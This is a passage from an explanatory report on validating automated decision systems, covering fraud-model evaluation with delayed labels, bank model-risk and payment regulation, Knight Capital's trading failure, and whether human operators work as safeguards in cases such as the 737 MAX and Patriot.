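Dal Pozzolo and his co-authors did much to bring these conditions into research. Their first paper in the series (Dal Pozzolo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2014) covered rare frauds and changing data. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) then covered the few cases that investigators label quickly and the many labels that arrive later. The fullest study used more than 75 million online payments made over three years, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues objected that most earlier research had assumed every label would arrive by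 the next day.

In one study, researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day and that all other labels arrived a week late. They trained one model on the investigators' findings and another on the late labels, then averaged the two scores. This produced more precise alerts than one model trained on all the labels together. Giving more weight to under-represented cases, the usual remedy for biased samples, made the alerts less precise because it reduced the influence of the riskiest payments, which were the most useful for finding fraud.

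The model trained only on investigators' findings chose the top alerts well but was by far the worst at ranking all payments. A bank should therefore choose a measure that matches how it will use the model. Precision among the top 100 cards suits a team of investigators, while automatic declines require good estimates near the threshold for declining a payment.

The study also withheld card numbers from the models to avoid inflating their scores. In historical data, a stolen card may show several frauds on different days, and a model could score well by memorising its number. In service, the bank would block the card after detecting the first fraud, so there would be no later frauds on that card for the model to detect.

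### Testing a new model

In the simplest realistic test, a team trains the model on earlier payments and tests it on later ones. Manapat's example team, working at the end of December, trains on payments from January to September and validates on those from October. It leaves out the last 60 days because too few disputes have arrived. If the team mixed the months at random, the model could learn from the later stages of an attack and be tested on the earlier ones. The time-ordered test shows how the model would have performed on October's approved payments. That result is already two months old when the model enters service, and it doesn't reliably show how the model would perform on payments that the old model declined.

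In shadow running, the new model scores live payments but has no effect on them. This shows whether it meets its time limit, handles missing data and produces a sensible number of alerts. It uses computing power and engineers' time but puts no customers at risk. However, the bank can check the new model's decisions only on payments that the old model approved, because it finds out over the following weeks which of those were fraudulent. If the new model would approve a payment that the old one declined, the bank will never know whether it was right.

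A champion-challenger trial lets the new model make real decisions for a small, random share of customers. Suppose the challenger receives 5% of the cards, or 500,000 payments a day. The champion would miss about 100 frauds a day among them, while a challenger with 85% recall would miss 75. Over a week, the champion would miss 700 and the challenger 525, a difference far too large to be chance if the frauds are independent. The bank must still wait weeks for the disputes. The small share limits the risk. If the challenger caught only 60% of frauds, the trial would cost an extra €10,000 a day, compared with €200,000 for a full replacement.

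Fraudsters can distort such a trial. If the challenger refuses a stolen card, the thief may try another card that happens to be in the champion's group, which makes the champion look worse. A trial also evaluates only the models included in it.

A small random control group avoids both the one-sidedness of shadow running and the restriction to two models. The bank approves a random fraction of the payments it would normally decline and observes the results. In Manapat's illustration, a processor handles a million payments and its model would block 100,000 of them. The processor lets a random 5% of these through, and 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that the model would block, so the 100,000 probably include about 80,000 frauds. The processor knows of another 10,000 frauds among the payments the model approved, so the model catches about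 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%.

For the bank in the earlier example, releasing 1% of declined payments would mean releasing about 580 a day, including 80 frauds. The frauds would cost €8,000, but avoiding 500 false declines would save €2,500. The net cost of €5,500 a day is modest compared with the €800,000 of fraud the system prevents daily. After one week of releases, once the disputes had arrived, the bank could estimate its precision of 13.8% to within about one percentage point.

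Manapat recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. The drawback is that if the company releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each release represents 10,000 payments in the estimates. Stripe saw its estimates jump as such payments entered or left the 90-day measuring period. The releases must also be independent of one another, so the company should release or block all payments in a session together, because fraudsters often retry a card several times.

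Even a perfect random sample describes the past, because fraud labels arrive late. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that nobody can guarantee the current error rate of automatic decisions from late labels without assuming something about how quickly fraud changes. The proof imagines two worlds that have produced exactly the same data so far, although today's automatic decisions are all right in one and all wrong in the other. Because the data are identical, no calculation from them can distinguish the two worlds.

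Deng therefore requires the bank to state in advance how fast the error rate might rise, and reduces the permitted error accordingly. Suppose the bank accepts fraud in up to 0.5% of automatically approved payments, its random checks are 30 days old on average, and it allows for a rise of 0.01 percentage points a day. Over 30 days the allowance comes to 0.3 points, which lowers the permitted error to 0.2%. By the formula for clean test records, the bank then needs about 1,500 checks that find no fraud, instead of 600. Deng's own calculation is stricter because it covers many thresholds and dates at once. If the checks were 50 days old on average, the allowance would equal the whole 0.5% limit, and no number of checks would be enough.

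Deng tested the method on three public data sets with simulated checks. Assuming no change in fraud, it automated 67% to 84% of decisions but required human reviews equal to 24% to 46% of the total number of cases. At ten million payments a day, even 24% would mean 2.4 million reviews a day. The study is more useful for explaining which claims evidence can support than as a ready-made process for a large bank.

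### Vendors' claims and payment foundation models

The companies that sell fraud detection publish impressive results, nearly all from their own measurements:

| Claim | Published basis | What a buyer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard: detection rates up 20% on average and as much as 300% in some cases | Initial modelling | The starting rates: a 300% rise is possible only if the old system caught at most a quarter of frauds |
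| Mastercard: more than 85% fewer false positives | Its own analysis | The starting rate, and whether recall stayed the same |
| Stripe: 38% less fraud on average, with under 0.05% of legitimate payments blocked | A company guide | The baseline for the 38%, and how Stripe estimated the outcomes of blocked payments |

These claims may well be true. Stripe, for example, sees cards across millions of businesses and by 2018 had a method for estimating how blocked payments would have turned out. If the engine in the example flagged only 0.05% of legitimate payments and still caught 80% of frauds, its precision would rise from 13.8% to about 62%. But a buyer can't assume both rates would hold for its own customers.

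The newest claims concern payment foundation models, which developers train on huge numbers of transactions and then adapt to several tasks. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* reports that Stripe's model raised the detection rate for card testing from 59% to 97%. The Stack reports a 64% improvement for card-testing attacks on large businesses, which is probably the same result, since 97 is 64% more than 59. Stripe acknowledges that it receives no ready-made labels for card testing, so both detection rates depend on how it identifies an attack. Without the false-alarm rate, it is also unclear how many legitimate customers the improvement affected.

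Visa's researchers have described two such models. *TransactionGPT* (2025) lists strict limits on response time as a design constraint. *TREASURE* (2025) adds signals from the payment network, such as the codes that banks send when they decline a payment. These codes are informative, but they also reflect other systems' errors. If several banks wrongly decline payments to the same shop, a model that learns from those codes may lead other banks to do the same.

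*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026), from the payment company Ant International, combines payment histories, details of the current transaction, and links between customers. Its developers say it can learn from limited labels. This would help with training, because a model can learn normal spending patterns from unlabelled payments. But the bank would still have to wait just as long to find out how often the model is wrong.

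All these results come from the models' developers, and no independent comparison of payment foundation models on live card payments appears to be public. Some evidence suggests that a larger model doesn't always help. *CADENCE* (2026) describes results for PRAGMA, a family of models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers. On one task, predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the following month, the improvement was modest and hardly changed with a hundredfold increase in model size. Fraud detection may benefit more from larger models, but a bank with 40 milliseconds to score a payment has good reason to try the smallest version first.

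## What evidence do financial supervisors ask for?

A bank can use a fraud model without a certificate, but it must be able to show its supervisors that people have checked the model and are monitoring its results. Some financial rules go further. EU payment law makes one privilege depend on a measured fraud rate, and securities regulators require fixed limits on what a trading algorithm can send to the market.

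### The American guidance on models

US bank supervisors used to work from SR 11-7, guidance on model risk issued in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

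A bank should check a model more or less closely depending on its materiality, meaning how much business relies on the model's output and for what purpose. For example, a bank that screens ten million payments a day, averaging €100 each, uses its fraud-scoring model on €1 billion of payments daily, so it could hardly treat the model as immaterial.

Validators assess conceptual soundness by asking whether the design, assumptions and data suit the purpose. Training a fraud model on balanced samples inflates its scores, so one question is whether the developers corrected for this. Without the correction, an engine that declined payments at a raw score of 4.8% would refuse some with a true fraud probability of only one in 20,000. A test of how well the model ranks payments wouldn't reveal this error. For models whose reasoning is hard to follow, the agencies accept interpretability measures or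 a comparison with other models. The bank could run a simple statistical model beside the complex one and investigate the payments whose scores differ most.

Outcomes analysis compares the model's scores with what happened. If the model gave 100,000 approved payments a score of 0.4%, about 400 should turn out to be fraudulent, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40. If customers eventually dispute 520, the true risk is 0.52%, which is 30% higher than the score. The bank in the earlier example asked for proof of identity above about 0.55%, so these payments would still be below the threshold. But if the same error applied to a payment scored at 0.45%, its true risk would be nearly 0.59%, which is above the threshold. The bank itself decides how large a deviation calls for recalibration.

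Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in products, customers or markets have made earlier results less relevant. If the bank starts issuing cards to students who often shop abroad, the model may decline too many of their payments while its overall figures barely change.

All of this depends on effective challenge, meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to be objective and the standing to get changes made. Standing is probably the hardest to demonstrate. A validator who discovers the inflated scores a week before the busiest shopping day must be able to delay the release. A record of earlier releases that validators delayed or changed would be good evidence of this. The agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about the validator's position in the organisation.

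Many banks buy their fraud score from a vendor, who may keep the code secret. The agencies still consider it sound practice for the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to justify any customisation. The bank can measure performance itself, because it sees every score and eventually learns of the disputes. It can't discover from its own records which data the vendor used for training. The consultancy Charles River Associates, in CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), calls this a high bar for small banks with little leverage over a large vendor, and suggests shared validation standards. (CRA sells validation services.)

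The agencies have also proposed new guidance on suppliers in general. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies found banks applying the 2023 version too broadly, with heavy oversight even where the risk was low. In November, the agencies gave the public more time to comment (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

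SR 26-2 has no equivalent of aviation's permitted failure probabilities or development assurance levels, so two banks could follow it equally well and accept very different rates of false declines.

### Which parts of a fraud engine count as a model?

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no such theory behind them, as well as generative and agentic AI. (Agentic systems plan and carry out several steps by themselves.) A fraud engine may contain parts on both sides of the line:

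| Part of the engine | Does SR 26-2 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Learned fraud score | Yes. It is a statistical estimate, and the agencies include AI that is neither generative nor agentic |
| Rule that declines payments above a fixed amount | No. It is deterministic |
| Rule with a limit that analysts derived from fraud statistics | Unclear. The rule is deterministic, but statistics underlie its design |
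| Clustering that sorts customers into groups by spending | Unclear. CRA thinks the definition may exclude it |
| Foundation model trained to predict a customer's next payment | Unclear. The training resembles that of generative AI, even if the bank uses only a score |
| AI agent that investigates held payments and releases them | No. It is agentic |

A customer can't tell whether a blocking rule or the learned score caused a payment to be refused. If blocking rules caused 10,000 of the bank's false declines each day, even a flawless validation of the learned score would not prevent any of them. Excluding a single rule from the definition makes sense, but excluding thousands of interacting rules, as on Mastercard's platform, makes less sense. The agencies say that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for tools outside the definition, but they don't describe what those controls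 should be.

### The agencies' reasons and their critics

The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies say banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. They attribute the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. House Republicans complained that even "non-models" and low-risk processes had to meet burdensome validation standards, according to FindKnowDo's *House Republicans Urge Rescission of Four Banking Guidance Documents*. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) says the problem was greatest at community banks. The agencies left out generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on how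 banks use them.

An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework suited large language models poorly but criticises the agencies for removing it without a replacement. CRA points out that SR 26-2 defines model risk by its "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 also mentioned damage to reputation. The difference matters for false declines because most of the harm falls on customers, and the bank loses money only if those customers complain or leave.

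Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked the agencies in a letter to scrap several recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She argued that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

Supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) also states the promise more narrowly, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The change therefore matters most for a bank whose validation is weak but whose fraud losses are still normal. An examiner could previously object to the weak validation itself, but must now show that it amounts to an unsafe practice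 or a breach of law, and losses may have begun by then.

In November 2026, the OCC addressed part of the gap by giving its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the US government's new term for AI. Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no enforceable standards. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to attract closer attention. Examiners may ask about limits on an agent's permissions and number of actions, about tested fallbacks, and about kill switches, which stop the agent completely.

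The OCC's new framework sorts systems by what could go wrong. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. SR 26-2 starts from the technique used, so it may exclude the same simple rules however much money they control. The OCC's approach is better for a fraud engine and closer to aviation's development assurance levels.

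Supervisors are questioning banks about AI without waiting for binding rules. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the three US agencies are asking banks how they limit their AI agents, audit the agents' decisions and shut them down. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI.

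### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures that limit the harm from a model's weaknesses. The PRA also expects each bank to make a senior manager responsible for its whole framework for managing model risk.

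The British definition of a model is wider than the American one. Under it, a model's output may be qualitative, and the PRA doesn't exclude generative AI. The PRA also asks banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex deterministic rules that materially affect decisions, even if those rules don't count as models. Thousands of fraud rules would fit that description. But SS1/23 applies only to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, which leaves out many smaller banks and payment companies. Canada's definition is wider still. CRA describes it as covering essentially any algorithm that turns data into an output.

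The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a paper on good AI practice at banks in 2024. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines specifically for AI, covering all financial institutions, and took comments until the end of January 2026. Under the proposal, an institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and grade each by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. The proposal covers generative AI and agents, so the inventory would include the agent that releases held payments, but probably not a fixed blocking rule, because that isn't AI. MAS proposed a twelve-month transition after it issues the final guidelines, whose wording may differ from the draft.

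A bank that operates in all three countries could therefore have to give each country's supervisors different evidence about the same fraud-detection engine. CRA recommends keeping one inventory of every model and AI use, including its purpose and the people it affects, and mapping that inventory to each country's requirements.

### A fraud rate that decides who must prove their identity

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for online payments. The customer must prove their identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. A payment provider may skip this for a payment that its real-time analysis rates as low risk, but only while its overall fraud rate stays at or below a ceiling. The ceiling depends on the value of the payment:

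| Payment value up to | Ceiling for online card payments | Ceiling for online credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Above €500, this exemption is not available. The provider calculates a separate rate for cards and for transfers over a rolling period of 90 days:

```
fraud rate = value of unauthorised or fraudulent remote payments
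             ───────────────────────────────────────────────────
                        value of all remote payments
```

The calculation includes payments for which customers proved their identity, and it counts frauds even if the provider recovered the money. Suppose the bank's payments are all online card payments of €100. Its engine approves 9,942,050 a day, including 2,000 frauds, so the fraud rate is about 0.02%. The bank may therefore skip authentication only for low-risk payments of up to €250. If the engine's recall fell from 80% to 40%, it would miss 6,000 frauds a day, and the fraud rate would rise to just over 0.06%, breaching the ceiling for payments of up to €250.

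If the rate exceeds the ceiling, the provider must immediately tell its supervisor and explain how it will bring the rate down. If the rate stays above the ceiling for two consecutive quarters, the provider must stop using the exemption for payments in that value range. The provider may resume after one quarter at or below the ceiling, once it has given the supervisor evidence of this. An auditor must check the method, the model and the reported rates at least once a year. The auditor must be external in the first year and at least every three years after that.

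This evidence comes closest in this section to the measured failure rates used in aviation. It has a numerical limit that falls as the amount at stake rises, and the supervisor doesn't need to understand the model. But the measured rate is too low until customers have disputed all the missed frauds. If they have so far disputed only 800 of 2,000, the rate appears to be 0.008%, and the bank seems to qualify for the €500 range as well. A 90-day window reduces this error but doesn't remove it, because customers have had the least time to dispute the most recent payments. The formula also ignores false declines, so it wouldn't show whether a bank had lowered its fraud rate by refusing more honest customers.

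The European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The regulation keeps strong authentication and leaves the detailed exemptions to technical standards that the European Banking Authority will write. It applies only after a transition period, so the ceilings above still govern payments in 2026. Later standards could change them.

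### The EU AI Act and the three sectors

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. One of these is assessing a person's creditworthiness, though the same entry excludes AI used to detect financial fraud. CRA gives 2 December 2027 as the date the duties for creditworthiness systems start to apply, after a postponement agreed in 2026. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment.

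The exclusion depends on how the bank uses the system. If a bank used its fraud score to cut a customer's credit limit, it would be judging creditworthiness, and the exclusion would no longer apply. EU data protection law also restricts some fully automated decisions about people, however the AI Act classifies the system.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't cover the AI pilot of a combat aircraft. If the manufacturer sold the same software for civilian drones, that version would not be exempt. In civil aviation, lawmakers wanted to avoid adding a second approval process to EASA's, so they amended aviation law to require that future rules on AI safety components take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. This led EASA to propose specifications on AI trustworthiness.

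The Act's high-risk requirements therefore do not apply directly to the combat aircraft or the card-payment engine, but they do apply to a model that decides whether someone gets a small loan. The legislators based these boundaries partly on which other laws already apply, so an exemption does not show that a system is safe.

### Limits between an algorithm and the market

Trading has the nearest financial equivalent of an aircraft's safety monitor. A separate program checks each order from a trading algorithm against fixed limits before the order reaches the exchange:

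```
trading algorithm (complex function)
  → pre-trade limits on price, size and total exposure
  → exchange
```

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to the market. These brokers must have controls that block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an implausible price or size, and apparent duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a fast-trading customer can't switch them off. The broker must also review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

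EU rules on algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, are more specific. They require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them. A firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. If an algorithm repeats the same strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated person switches it back on.

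These limits don't check whether a trade is wise, so an algorithm can still lose a great deal of money through orders of normal size and price. The limit on total exposure is meant to catch this, but it works only if the system counts every order towards it and can block the next one.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the company lost more than $460 million. In its order of October 2013, the SEC traced the failure to a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

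Knight had updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. The new code reused a flag, an on/off setting in each order, that had once activated an old function called Power Peg.

| When | What happened | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code in the router | Removal of unused code |
| 2005 | Programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and didn't retest the function | Retesting after a change |
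| From 27 July 2012 | A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers | A written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation |
| 1 August, from about 8:01 | An internal system sent 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before trading opened, and nobody acted on them | An alert designed to make someone respond |
| 9:30 | The eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer knew when to stop | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
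| The following minutes | Unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit | A link between the limit and a control that could block orders |
| During the response | Engineers removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated Power Peg there too | A procedure for responding to such incidents, including when to disconnect the router |

The router produced more than four million trades while handling only 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At the average rate these positions grew, Knight would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second, but nothing enforced that limit. The company's main tool for monitoring its positions relied on people watching a screen and raised no automatic alarm.

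No learned component was involved, and each mistake was ordinary. Like the alignment function on Ariane 5, Power Peg kept running after it had lost its purpose. Comparing incoming and outgoing orders would have exposed the fault without any knowledge of Power Peg, because a router that receives an order for 1,000 shares should never buy 100,000.

The engineers' attempted repair shows why a fallback needs testing in the state the system will be in when people use it. They returned to the previous version, which is normally a sensible response to a faulty update, but incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so the old code was more dangerous than the new code.

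Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year when Knight's router malfunctioned. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and imposed a $12 million penalty, its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight had written procedures and had carried out reviews, but the reviews had not established whether its controls could stop a malfunctioning router. A supervisor who wants to know this needs to see a test in which the limit blocks a large number of faulty orders.

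A kill function that only cancels unexecuted orders would have done little to help Knight, because exchanges filled so many of its orders almost immediately. Knight needed a control that blocked new orders. Even then, it would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought, possibly at a loss. Unlike an aircraft that has pulled up into level flight and is out of danger from the ground, a trading firm that has stopped trading is still exposed to changes in the price of what it holds.

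## When does a human count as a safeguard?

Knight Capital's staff had warning emails and a screen that showed the company's positions, but nobody had designed either to make a person react in time. An argument that relies on an operator to intervene also needs evidence that the operator will do so in time.

### Conditions for relying on a person

A safety argument can credit a person who meets four conditions:

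- The person notices the problem.
- The person understands it well enough to choose the right response.
- The person has the time and authority to respond.
- The person responds correctly often enough for the risk involved.

The person must complete every step on the same occasion. Someone who completes each of four steps 95% of the time completes all four only 81% of the time. This would cut the accident rate to about a fifth. That reduction is useful, but it is small compared with the factor of 10,000 between the rates at which civil aviation permits major and catastrophic failure conditions.

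| Condition | Safety pilot in an AI-flown aircraft | Fraud analyst at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Notices | Feels a violent manoeuvre, but may miss a slow descent | Sees only the payments that the engine flags |
| Understands | Must tell a mistake from an unusual but sound tactic | Must judge a stranger's purchase from addresses, devices and card history |
| Has time | Plenty at 20,000 feet, a few seconds near the ground | None before a card payment goes through; minutes or days afterwards |
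| Has authority | Can switch off the AI | Can block the card, but may need a senior colleague |
| Acts correctly often enough | Testable in a simulator with planted faults | Measurable from customers' disputes, weeks later |

Time is the easiest condition to calculate. In the 30-degree dive described earlier, the aircraft loses 100 m every second, and a monitor with a half-second delay needs 187 m to recover it. A pilot who takes three seconds to notice, decide and pull needs 437 m. Below that height, the pilot can't count as a safeguard, however skilled. Auto GCAS takes full control because an unconscious pilot meets none of the conditions. A combat drone's operator may also lose all authority over the aircraft if an enemy jams the radio link.

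### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. In the original design, a high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it acted again five seconds later if the reading stayed high.

Boeing classed an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two classes below catastrophic. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, Boeing based this rating on assumptions about pilots that FAA guidance allowed. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and counter it with normal control movements, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the heavy control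 forces and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS moved).

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But they didn't simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement, so the pilots got none of the other warnings that the sensor would set off.

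The crews of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 346 people in total, also got those warnings. From take-off, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and heights. MCAS began to act only after the crews had retracted the flaps. On the Lion Air flight it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, though the last few only partly. The Ethiopian crew apparently found the right cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling back on the column. Shortly before impact the switches seem to have been back on, and MCAS acted once more.

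Both crews noticed that something was wrong and had full authority to act. The assumption failed because several alarms with one hidden cause pointed to different procedures, which made it hard for the crews to understand the problem in time. The NTSB stressed that it had not analysed the pilots' actions. It criticised the assessment for never examining how the combined alerts would affect a crew.

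The "major" rating permits a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. If an activation that the crew mishandles destroys the aircraft, and a crash may occur only once in a billion hours, then by a rough calculation crews may mishandle no more than one in 10,000 activations. By the formula for clean test records, showing this would take about 30,000 simulator trials without a failure. The actual process required no such figure, and a joint study by the FAA and industry had found in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

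The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Boeing and other manufacturers should reassess every case in which they had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking all possible alerts into account. Where pilots might respond differently, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training. The FAA should develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and require cockpit tools that show crews which action to take first. It should also alert other countries' regulators, who might have approved aircraft on similar assumptions.

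### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to manage each step. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, almost certainly successfully. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. These two shootdowns made up 18% of engagements, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

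Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar. Afterwards, commanders tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), written by an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, radar interference later produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so one fired at once. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit the F-18. The officer had the authority to give the order but either didn't know or had forgotten what it would do.

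The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would make sense under heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were about 41,000 friendly sorties and only nine missiles. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would concern friendly aircraft. For the same reason, a fraud engine has low precision when fraud is rare.

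Operators also had few means of checking the software. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and batteries often had weak links to other radars and headquarters. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also eroded officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the sky.

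The laboratory's team recommended more effective operator control and greater expertise, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, and the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control. Hawley agrees about expertise but is less hopeful about supervision. People are poor at watching a system that rarely fails, and he thinks it is unreasonable to expect them to supervise complex automation reliably. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. His account is personal, and he had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, but the failure of the standby arrangement supports him. Whether people can supervise reliably still matters for new weapons, because Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised defensive systems from senior review.

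### Stated trust and measured reliance

A questionnaire can measure how much people say they trust a machine. Their reliance on it shows in how often they accept its output, look away from it or take over. Safety depends on whether they rely on the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, so a good experiment has to include machine errors.

In slides from 2022, Javorsek outlined a way to measure how much a pilot relies on AI in air combat. The pilot supervises a semi-automated dogfight while doing a mission commander's work, and an eye tracker in the helmet records how the pilot divides attention between the two tasks. Presumably, a pilot who relies on the AI will spend more time on the commander's work. The slides describe the method as under exploration and report no participants or results. Eye movements alone wouldn't show whether the reliance was justified, since looking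 away from a dependable AI is sensible.

Javorsek also proposed counting flight hours per disengagement, as developers of self-driving cars count miles. This measure has the same ambiguity. Safety pilots never switched off the AI during the X-62A dogfights, which suggests that it flew safely, but a pilot who had stopped paying attention would have recorded no disengagements either. Planting a few dangerous errors in a simulator and counting how many the pilot catches would distinguish the two cases.

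Experiments with fraud analysts have measured both stated confidence and performance. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), three professional analysts judged real past transactions from an online merchant. All the transactions had scores in the uncertain range of the merchant's model, and about 15% were fraudulent. The analysts could approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score, with 500 transactions for each version. The table includes LIME, one of the study's three explanation methods, which lists the features that most affected the score.

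| What the analysts saw | Average time | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | "Sure" of their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 79 s | 77% | 49% | 12% of cases |
| Data and score | 51 s | 82% | 49% | 24% |
| Data, score and LIME explanation | 58 s | 83% | 39% | 36% |

Analysts felt sure three times as often but caught no more fraud. (The drop to 39% wasn't statistically significant.) None of the explanation methods reduced the money lost through wrong decisions, and together they made the analysts slower. When shown random or irrelevant explanations, the analysts reported less confidence but performed much the same. A bank that asked its analysts whether explanations helped would therefore have been misled.

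The score saved time, largely because analysts escalated 2.2% of cases instead of 5.9%, and the study counted ten minutes for each escalation. But it didn't help them find more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model and the analysts were picking up the same signals. If so, analysts tend to miss the frauds that the model misses, and a calculation that treats the analysts as an independent second channel would overestimate how much fraud the two catch together.

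Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. An earlier experiment with the same three analysts, reported in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), found that seeing the score cut accuracy from 62% to 51% on a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent. This drop could reflect automation bias, but the statistical evidence was weak (p = 0.08), and the analysts also agreed with one another less often once they saw the score. They would have agreed more if they had all simply followed it. The later study, with the true fraud rate and larger samples, found that the score improved accuracy. Both experiments introduced the information in the same order for everyone, so practice may explain part of the changes. They are too small to settle how strong automation bias is among fraud analysts, but they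 show that a bank can't assume a score makes its reviewers better or worse without measuring it.

### Too many alerts for too few analysts

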